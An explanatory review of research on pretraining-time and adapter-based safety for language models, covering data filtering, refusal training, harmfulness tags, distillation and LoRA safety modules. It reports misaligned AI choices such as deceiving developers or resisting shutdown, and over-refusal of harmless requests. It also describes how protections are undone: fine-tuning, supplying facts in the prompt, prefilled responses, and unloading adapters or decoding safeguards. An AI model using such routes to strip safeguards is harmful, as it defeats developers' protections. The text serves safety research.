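Pretraining can leave a model without dangerous knowledge, or it can make the model tend to decline harmful requests that it is able to fulfill. A jailbreak can overcome that tendency without changing the weights, but it can't extract facts that the weights don't contain. However, a user can supply the missing facts. Withholding knowledge also doesn't prevent harms that require no special knowledge, such as a threatening letter, which any fluent model can write.

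### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

For the main filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. To find that material, they had a language model list terms from 24,453 biology documents, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms.

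The stronger filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage of training on higher-quality text. In the weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage to save harmless text, such as advice to cover a cough so as not to spread pathogens. It cleared about half of them, so the filter deleted 5.0% of the documents in that stage. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as the training.

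The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, whose questions cover harmless knowledge that experts chose as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. When the researchers scored complete answers instead of a choice of letter, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. These models showed no clear loss of general ability.

Someone with access to the weights can try to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, and the models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, is a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when they represent the target subject. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, but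 left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

Three hundred million tokens is not a large amount. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but they did not test how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

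A simpler way around filtering is to supply the missing information in the prompt, which requires no access to the weights. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had not removed their ability to read and apply a text. Circuit breaking, however, blocked this attack, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. Fine-tuning a model and also supplying the abstract defeated every defence tested.

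O'Brien (2026) wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025 he had argued that a model adds little if its user can already look up the facts. He changed his mind, partly because he knows how to program and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. If a capable model helps people who already have the knowledge, keeping that knowledge out of its weights removes only part of the risk.

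### How easily the knowledge comes back

Filtering whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in a harmless article, or delete a harmless article because of one sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. With medical tokens removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

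Rathi and Radford also trained the token-filtered models to refuse medical questions, and this training generalised better than it did in an unfiltered model. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their software took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted medical documents. In simplified form, that step is

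$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the model's loss on the medical text, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to make the loss smaller, so adding it makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed model 2.09 million, 20 times as many. In the smallest model, the ratio was only three. RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, multiplied the requirement by about 1.5 at the largest size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

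This filtered model recovered after 0.10 million tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* had not recovered after 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller, and their measure was easier to satisfy. Average loss on medical papers can fall as soon as a model picks up the vocabulary and style, whereas answering WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts. The number of tokens a model withstood is therefore of little use without the target the attacker had to reach.

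Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI also removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around 3 trillion weights. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. The reduction was probably small because Moonshot kept the general coding data, and finding a vulnerability draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

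### Harmful behaviour learned from safe text

A model can also combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using made-up drugs and their effects. The training text could state that drug B leads to heart failure, as a medical reference might. If the model was then asked for something that causes heart failure, naming drug B counted as harmful.

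Researchers deleted every statement that ran in the harmful direction, from a bad effect to its cause, then pretrained a small model on the rest and taught it to refuse. The model still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of tests when the attacker supplied the opening of its response, and in 43.2% after benign fine-tuning, because it had learned to reverse the harmless statements. Deleting every mention of a bad effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The percentages won't carry over to real models, because the training data described a simple world and the model had only 135 million weights. The trade-off probably will, because a model that can reason about side effects has much of what it needs to misuse them.

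### How SafeLM was made

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined most of the disposition methods in SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. They first had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web documents for risk, from 0 (safe) to 5, and trained a small classifier on the ratings. They then scored the corpus with both the classifier and a larger language model, and used the higher score for each document so that they would miss fewer unsafe ones.

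Documents that scored 0 stayed as they were. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote those that scored 1 to 3, keeping the information and explaining the danger. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens.

The researchers turned the worst documents, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations for variety. They then had a model turn the dialogues into moral education articles, which present the same lessons in the style of an educational website.

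The last step was to insert harmfulness tags. The software placed a special marker at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. The model therefore learned to expect the marker where text is harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this expectation while the model answers. It extends several candidate responses at once and, for each candidate $y$ to a prompt $x$, computes

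$$r(y) = p_\theta(\text{marker} \mid x, y)$$

which is the probability that the marker would come next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest $r$ and continues with the most probable of the others.

Before any post-training, a model pretrained on ordinary web text completed 44% of harmful prompts, and SafeLM completed 11%. Safety post-training then brought the ASR of all versions close to zero, so at that stage they looked equally safe. The differences returned after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. Maini and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the ASR after this fine-tuning:

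| Pretraining text | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags as well | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. O'Brien and colleagues, whose own filtering succeeded, suggest a reason for the difference. Filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts that appear in few documents, but willingness to comply with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model may learn to resist such requests better if it has seen examples of them. They present this as speculation, but it fits both sets of results.

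Tags added only during post-training were much less durable, with an ASR of about 30% after the same fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also describe tags as substantially less effective without SafeBeam. Because SafeBeam is part of the serving software, an operator can switch it off and sample normally. The 20.0% figure is therefore a better measure of the protection the weights alone provide.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered versions of Maini and colleagues' model did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing several worked examples could still bypass the filtered versions' refusals.

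### Reflections and self-monitoring

Li and colleagues' method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, teaches a model to check its text for safety as it generates it. The method splits each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words, uses a small classifier to judge each segment, and inserts the verdict directly after it. After an unsafe verdict, it also inserts an end-of-text signal so the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses the same format. SafeLM's tags are placed at random positions and can come before the harmful passage, whereas these verdicts always follow the text they judge.

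The main model had 1.7 billion weights and learned from 100 billion tokens. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned to write reflections only in post-training. The main model also raised slightly more false alarms. It resisted attacks on its prompts better than both SafeLM and a standard model, and versions with up to 4 billion weights kept the advantage over a standard model.

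The results under fine-tuning depend on who controls the process. When a customer fine-tuned through a provider, the model's attack success rate (ASR) was 0% after training on mathematics and 7% after training on harmful examples. SafeLM and the standard model both exceeded 75% after training on harmful examples, but the comparison was uneven. The provider mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data for all the models, but made only the first model begin every response with a reflection. Someone who holds the weights can leave out both measures, and the first model's ASR then rose to 20.75% after training on mathematics and 79.5% after training on harmful examples.

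### Text about well-behaved AI

Safety can also mean that a model does not deceive its developers or resist being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this behaviour depends on how pretraining text portrays AI. They wrote questions that describe a high-stakes situation and offer an AI two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that it goes against the developers' intentions. They then generated articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces similar situations and acts well. These made up about 1% of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion weights.

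The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Filtering out most text about AI lowered it only to 31%, and adding text about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%. Each of these questions had thousands of matching documents in the added text, so the model may partly have memorised the expected choice. On a separate set of questions without matching documents, which is a better test, the share fell from 40% to 6%.

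The difference persisted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the altered model made the misaligned choice 9% of the time and the standard model 34%. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The models only chose between two written actions, which is very different from running as agents that could carry them out. The method also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful data starts to misbehave more broadly.

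### When to start

Most of these experiments applied their changes from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, first on safe text only and then on a mixture with SafeLM's rewritten documents, refusals and tags. They introduced the mixture after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never.

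They tested each model with SafeBeam and with top-k sampling, a standard method that draws the next token from the few most probable ones. The safest starting points were:

| Test | Top-k sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Automatically optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

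Starting early plausibly helps SafeBeam because the method relies on the model's estimate of where the marker belongs, which improves with more training. Models that saw the tags early in training also had activations that separated safe from harmful text more cleanly. For top-k sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that models learn safety better after they have learned language and general facts, but they did not test this. Neither idea explains the last row, where a delayed start worked better with SafeBeam.

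A later start also means less safety text in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Quantity alone can't explain the results, since the models with the most safety text were not always the safest. The reported error ranges come from repeated sampling of answers, so they don't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs. The evidence for trying a delayed start is stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

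Two other studies also found that an intervention need not begin at the start of training. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added in the last tenth of training. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppression was harder to undo when it began later. In larger models, though, an early start kept most of that resistance (about 85% at 521 million weights) and did less damage to other subjects.

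### Passing native safety to another model

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model again to make it safer. Shang and colleagues tested whether distillation could transfer native safety, which a model acquires in pretraining and keeps through fine-tuning, from SafeLM to a student model with ordinary pretraining.

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. Shang and colleagues instead used on-policy distillation. The student writes a response $\hat y$ to a safety-related prompt $x$, and both models then give their probabilities for the next token at every position of that response. The loss is

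$$\ell_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_l D_{\text{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, q_l)\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and $p_l$ and $q_l$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position $l$. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one harmful and one safe. If the student gives each a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the loss at that position is about 1.61. It falls to zero once the student agrees with the teacher. Because the student wrote the text, the correction comes at the points where the student itself goes wrong, including some that the teacher would never have reached.

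This loss made up 70% of the training objective. The other 30% came from ordinary instruction-following examples, to preserve the student's abilities. Every model in the comparison had safety post-training, then fine-tuning on school mathematics. SafeLM and all the students below have 1.7 billion weights. Utility is average accuracy on four tests, measured before the fine-tuning.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Change in points | Utility |
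|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | +0.64 | 27.42% |
| Standard model, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | +11.58 | 48.00% |
| Student taught on SafeLM's responses | 0.31% | 15.47% | +15.16 | 46.51% |
| Student taught on its own responses by a post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | +14.04 | 48.12% |
| Student taught on its own responses by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | +5.00 | 48.20% |

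Only the last student kept most of its safety, so the method needs both a safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy training. This student's safety persists as native safety does, but it isn't strictly native because it was added after the student's own pretraining.

The method worked less well across model families, where the teacher and student split text into different tokens. A Llama student with 8 billion weights reached an ASR of 11.86% after fine-tuning, compared with 16.66% after safety post-training alone. The method's advantage over post-training also disappeared as the share of unsafe examples in the fine-tuning data grew. At 10%, the 1.7-billion-weight student was still somewhat safer than the post-trained model, at 51.0% against 57.4%. From 20% upwards, the two were about equally unsafe, while SafeLM stayed much safer than either.

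Distillation can similarly pass on ignorance. With a *Deep Ignorance* model as the teacher, a student with 7 billion weights scored 31.3% on WMDP-Bio and 32.0% after benign fine-tuning. The same student treated with RMU rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. The distilled student had lower average utility, at 51.4% compared with 56.9%.

### Costs and objections

Pretraining takes a lot of computation, and a mistake in the safety data can mean repeating it. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. For a developer who is going to pretrain a model anyway, the only extra work is preparing the text. Filtering takes little computation, but rewriting 100 billion tokens with another language model takes considerably more. Distillation, or adding safety data late in pretraining, can avoid a full run.

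SafeLM's low utility score is probably due mostly to less training, although Shang and colleagues treat it as a sign that safety pretraining reduces ability. SafeLM scored 27.42% and barely beat guessing on two of the four tests. The standard model in their comparison, SmolLM2, learned from about 11 trillion tokens, while Sam and colleagues' versions of the SafeLM recipe had 600 billion. Maini and colleagues found about equal abilities in models with similar training. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the model with safety interventions from the start averaged 37.2% on ability tests, and the one without any averaged 36.1%. Losses are clearer in subjects close to the one developers remove. Even filtering alone made Glarou and Jaggi's models worse at biology, although the researchers had tried to preserve it.

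Apart from Moonshot's, all of these results come from models with at most 8 billion weights, and it isn't clear whether the methods will work better or worse in larger ones. Filtering and suppression became more effective as models grew in the medical experiments. But O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to stop working as capabilities improve, and a model that reasons better should be better at working out what its training text left out.

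Safety pretraining also fixes a policy before anyone has used the model. Before training began, SafeLM's developers had to decide what its refusal dialogues should reject in categories such as adult content, hacking and privacy violations. The persistence that makes safety learned in pretraining valuable also makes mistakes in those decisions harder to correct. Filtering the training data is even less selective, because it withholds the knowledge from every user. A provider could restore that knowledge for verified users by supplying documents or fine-tuning a separate copy, but an attacker can do the same with an open-weight model.

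## Safety held in an adapter

Training an adapter is one of the least compute-intensive ways to add safety behaviour after pretraining, the stage at which adding it takes the most compute. A developer freezes a finished model's weights and trains a small module that makes the model refuse harmful requests. If the module stays in its own file, the developer can update it without changing the model, but an operator can also leave it out.

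### How a safety adapter learns to refuse

Training a safety adapter usually uses the same supervised loss as refusal training in the weights. It changes only the two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product LoRA adds to a weight matrix. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. The developer chooses the adapter's rank and which matrices in which layers to adapt.

The training data can consist entirely of harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the DirectRefusal dataset, in which each answer is a one-sentence thought about not answering, followed by a refusal. When Huang and colleagues used such examples to fine-tune all the weights of a reasoning model, its accuracy fell by about half. The data contains no examples of answering harmless questions, so the model's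 helpfulness depends on how little the adapter changes what the frozen weights compute.

### Separate and merged adapters

An operator who doesn't load a separate safety adapter gets exactly the original model, with whatever refusals it already had. Once someone has merged the adapter into the weights, the operator can no longer unload it.

Merging the safety adapter into the model's weights gives little protection if the original model is public, because anyone can download the original instead. It helps more when the developer releases only the merged weights.

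Keeping adapters separate makes it easier to respond to new attacks. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist them in three rounds, one group per round. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while the model's MMLU score dropped by less than one point. Mou, Zhou and colleagues call the adapters "plug-and-play" patches, but their experiments add patches and never remove one. If a later patch is trained on a model that already contains the earlier ones, removing an early patch could weaken the later ones.

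### How little capacity is enough

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning harms reasoning because it changes the weights in many unnecessary directions. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the changes had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, so they were spread over dozens of directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman then trained adapters on that model and on two smaller ones, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and reasoning stayed close to its original level.

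Experiments on the largest model tested adapters of different sizes and positions. A rank-one adapter gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on a mathematics competition test and nearly the best on difficult science questions. Each feed-forward block in the model has three matrices, and adapting only the up-projection worked at least as well as adapting all three. Adapting layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 gave a better balance than adapting layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. A rank-one adapter on the up-projections of those 16 middle layers has only about 300,000 trained parameters, or 0.002% of the model's total.

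These experiments used plain harmful questions and no jailbreaks. They suggest that some of the apparent reasoning loss from full fine-tuning was over-refusal. The usual coding test supplies the start of the model's response. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that opening because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused.

They explain the advantage of a low rank with a simplified linear model. Suppose the safety task needs rank $r_s$ and the adapter has a rank $r$ at least that large. Then, apart from a negligible term, the loss on the original task is at most

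$$L_{\text{original}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_s}{d}$$

where $d$ measures how many directions the original ability is spread over and $C$ is the loss from always predicting zero. If safety needs rank one and the adapter has rank four, the limit is 3% of $C$ when $d = 100$ but 60% when $d = 5$. The harm comes from the spare rank. Once the adapter has learned the safety task, training uses the remaining directions to erase the strongest parts of the original ability, because those parts add a little noise to the safety task.

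The model assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular input directions, so it can't be evidence that safety and reasoning are separate. It predicts that adapters will do worse when the original ability is simpler. Consistent with this, LoRA gave a poor balance on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is small and has no reasoning training.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Mou and colleagues nevertheless got good results on three larger models without reasoning training. They compared an adapter trained on 4,000 refusals with full fine-tuning on either the same refusals or those refusals plus 12,000 ordinary examples.

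| Model and training | ASR, WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full, refusals only | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full, refusals only | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
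| LoRA, refusals only | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Full, refusals only | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Full, mixed data | 29.4% | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

Full fine-tuning on refusals alone gave the lowest ASR but damaged the models badly. They scored 9.3% and 6.3% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, which suggests they were refusing questions more than they had lost knowledge. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless instructions. LoRA avoided most of this damage without any ordinary training examples. It was much less effective with preference optimisation, which left Qwen's ASR at 29.4%. Very low ranks also tended to reduce general performance, so the success of rank one in reasoning models doesn't hold generally.

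To explain LoRA's advantage, Mou and colleagues compared the input directions that the original matrices respond to most strongly with those that the safety update responds to. If the two sets are perpendicular, the update produces almost no output for an ordinary input along the first set. The largest overlaps were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. LoRA's updates were larger than full fine-tuning's in most layers, but they changed the activations less on harmless prompts.

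LoRA's overlap of less than 0.1 is about what unrelated directions would give. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, and even the largest of several thousand such overlaps would usually be below 0.1. Mou and colleagues' comparison with adapters for finance and coding is better evidence that safety is unusual, because those adapters overlapped more with the original model and damaged it more.

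Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the explanation more directly by removing the overlap from trained adapters. In the better version of this method, they had to strengthen the remaining update to keep the model safe, and the gains were modest and inconsistent. Low overlap may help, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason adapters preserve ability.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that ordinary LoRA usually ends up less safe than full fine-tuning because safety directions are mixed with unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to find in training. Their method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many specific features. It picks the features that differ most between safe and unsafe responses and uses their directions to initialise LoRA's matrix $B$. On Gemma-2-9B, the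 resulting adapter reached a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning, while training only 0.19% as many parameters as the full model contains.

Their theorem gives weaker support. It shows that the difference between two average activations can recover only one direction of a larger safety subspace, but ordinary LoRA doesn't use that difference, and a rank-16 adapter can learn 16 directions.

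### Scaling the adapter to the risk

An ordinary adapter acts on every prompt. *CLEAR* (2026) instead adds a gate, a small network that scores the risk of each prompt from 0 to 1, and multiplies the adapter's update by that score:

$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h$$

Suppose one user asks for a recipe for leftover rice and another asks for an email that tricks a coworker into revealing her password. The software runs each prompt through the model with the adapter off. It averages the activations from three middle and late layers and passes the result to the gate, which might give the recipe a score of 0.05 and the email 0.95. The software processes each prompt again with the adapter scaled by the prompt's score. The recipe request gets 5% of the safety update, so the model answers almost as it would have without the adapter. The email request gets 95%, which pushes the model towards a refusal.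 The score stays fixed for the whole response.

The gate and the adapter train together on about 260,000 labelled prompts from WildJailbreak, but the adapter learns responses only for the harmful ones. One part of the gate's loss penalises wrong classifications. Another compares pairs of prompts and adds

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (g_{\text{harmful}} - g_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

With a margin $m$ of 0.7, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give none. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results were:

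| Training | ASR, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

The gate preserved most of the mathematics score but not the MMLU score, so it evidently opened on some of the exam questions. On Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR refused 9.6% of the harmless requests, while the always-on adapter refused 4.4%.

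Tests on Qwen models suggest that the gate accounts for only part of the fall in attack success rate (ASR). In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, the gate's average scores for harmful and harmless prompts differed by only 0.09, so the adapter must have acted at similar strength on both. ASR still fell from 22.5% to 0.25%. In the model with 7 billion weights, the difference in scores was 0.24, and the gate ranked prompts by risk much more accurately.

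The extra pass takes at most as much computation as processing the prompt once more, and adds none for each token of the response. If every token takes the same amount of computation, the pass adds about 9% for a 50-token question with a 500-token answer, and about 91% for a 2,000-token document with a 200-token summary. The percentage increase in delay is usually smaller, because the hardware can process all the prompt's tokens together but has to generate the response one token at a time.

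Running the first pass with the adapter off also means that the gate always receives activations from the same frozen model. This matters because a probe trained on one version of a model can become less accurate when LoRA updates change the model, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found. The probe's error was 5.4 to 7.0 times as high after safety training as after general training, although the uncertainty was wide. A company that adds its own task adapter to the base model could make CLEAR's gate less accurate in the same way.

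Since CLEAR scores only the prompt, it can't correct a low score if the response turns harmful. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that process both images and text, keeps deciding whether to apply its adapter as the response goes on. Its gate is either open or closed, and while it is closed, each next-token distribution is exactly the frozen model's. In both methods the software has to vary the adapter's strength, so the adapter can't be merged into the model's weights, and an operator can always turn the protection off.

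### Safety experts with an adjustable setting

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) add much larger modules in *UpSafe°C*. They train a simple classifier on each layer's activations and choose the three layers that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. In each, they keep the original feed-forward block and add three copies of it, called safety experts. A router scores the four blocks for each token and combines the outputs of the top two.

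Training has two stages. The first trains the safety experts and the router on 1,000 harmful requests while the original block stays frozen and unused. The second trains only the router, on the same requests and 915 harmless ones, to choose when to use the safety experts. An operator can then adjust a "safety temperature" $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Before the router chooses, the software adds $(0.5-\tau)C$ to the original block's score and $(\tau-0.5)C/3$ to each safety expert's, where $C$ is a constant. A setting of 0.5 leaves the scores unchanged, and higher values favour the safety experts.

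At that middle setting, Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 90.8% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 65.2% originally and 77.6% with a LoRA adapter. It also answered slightly more harmless requests than it did originally. For Qwen2.5-7B, safety rose from 40.4% to 72.4%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 96.4% to 82.0%. The safety figures use a lenient standard, counting a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the worst of five ratings.

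The experts involved training about 1.6 billion parameters in the Llama model, roughly 75 times as many as the adapter. They made the model 19.8% larger, but computation rose by only 7.3% because the router uses two blocks at a time. The best layers were again in the middle of the network. The adjustable setting lets a provider choose a stricter policy without retraining. However, the original blocks remain, and Sun, Yu and colleagues treat a setting of zero as equivalent to the original model, so anyone who controls the setting can undo the protection.

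### When a task adapter weakens safety

Most companies use adapters to teach a model a task, and this can weaken the refusals already in its weights. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples, which raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 2.7% to 60.6%. They included the unsafe examples because harmless data alone had inconsistent effects.

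Their method repairs the adapter after training. It needs the model both before and after the developer's post-training, and takes the difference between the two sets of weights, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. The main input and output directions of $V$ serve as an estimate of where safety is. The method then divides the adapter's update into four parts, according to whether each part's input and output directions lie inside the estimated safe subspace. It keeps the part that is inside on both sides and multiplies each of the others by

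$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{inside}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

where $E$ is the sum of the squared entries in a part. Suppose the inside part has an $E$ of 1, the two mixed parts have 1 each and the outside part has 7. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 1.5, so the mixed parts shrink to 60% of their size and the outside part to about 18%. Finally, the method finds the closest update with the adapter's original rank.

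| Model and adapter | ASR, Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction following | ASR, Gemma-3-4B | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Uncorrected | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

SafeLoRA uses the same kind of weight difference, but projects selected parts of the update fully onto the estimated subspace. It worked on Gemma but failed on Llama, while CSULoRA worked on both and kept most or all of what the adapter had learned. The evaluation counted refusals by matching keyword patterns, so the exact rates are unreliable, but counting errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on Llama.

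### Whether safety and ability are separable

CSULoRA assumes that the main directions of post-training are safer than others. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main post-training directions. This made the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than keeping the same amount along random directions did. The main directions seem to strongly affect behaviour of any kind.

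They also removed those directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and ability fell faster than when they removed random directions. CSULoRA may therefore work partly by shrinking the update, which could weaken what the model learned from 1,000 unsafe examples before it weakens what the model learned from 19,000 useful ones. Shrinking the same adapters along random directions would test this, but Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared their method only with other repairs. They acknowledge that their subspace is a proxy and may include directions unrelated to safety.

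The results on safety adapters don't contradict those of Ponkshe and colleagues. A small update can add refusals with little effect on ability even if no part of the original weights contains only safety. Training has to find only one such update, and the adapter experiments show that it often can. Separating safety from ability in the original weights would require everything the model learned about safety in post-training to lie in directions that other abilities don't use.

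Separability is a disadvantage when an attacker can unload the adapter, because removing an adapter that barely affects ability leaves the model almost as capable. Without its adapter, the attack success rate (ASR) for Mou and colleagues' Llama model would rise from 0.5% back to 18.3%, while its mathematics score would change only from 45.6% to 45.8%. The reasoning models in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments had much weaker refusals than this Llama model before an adapter was added.

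An attacker who has only the merged weights has to retrain or edit the model. If safety and ability are entangled in those weights, removing safety could also reduce ability. This entanglement was not much of an obstacle when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, which they had chosen partly for its small effect on other behaviour.

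## Safety held in a learned prefix

A learned prefix works through the model's input, unlike an adapter. In that respect it resembles a written safety prompt, such as "Generate safe responses", that the operator places before the user's text.

### From written words to trained vectors

An operator can write a safety prompt in a minute, use it with almost any model and read it later to check its instructions. However, safety prompts are highly sensitive to exact wording, according to *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 papers on prompt attacks and defences. In the review's own tests, adding a defence sometimes turned a safe answer into a harmful one.

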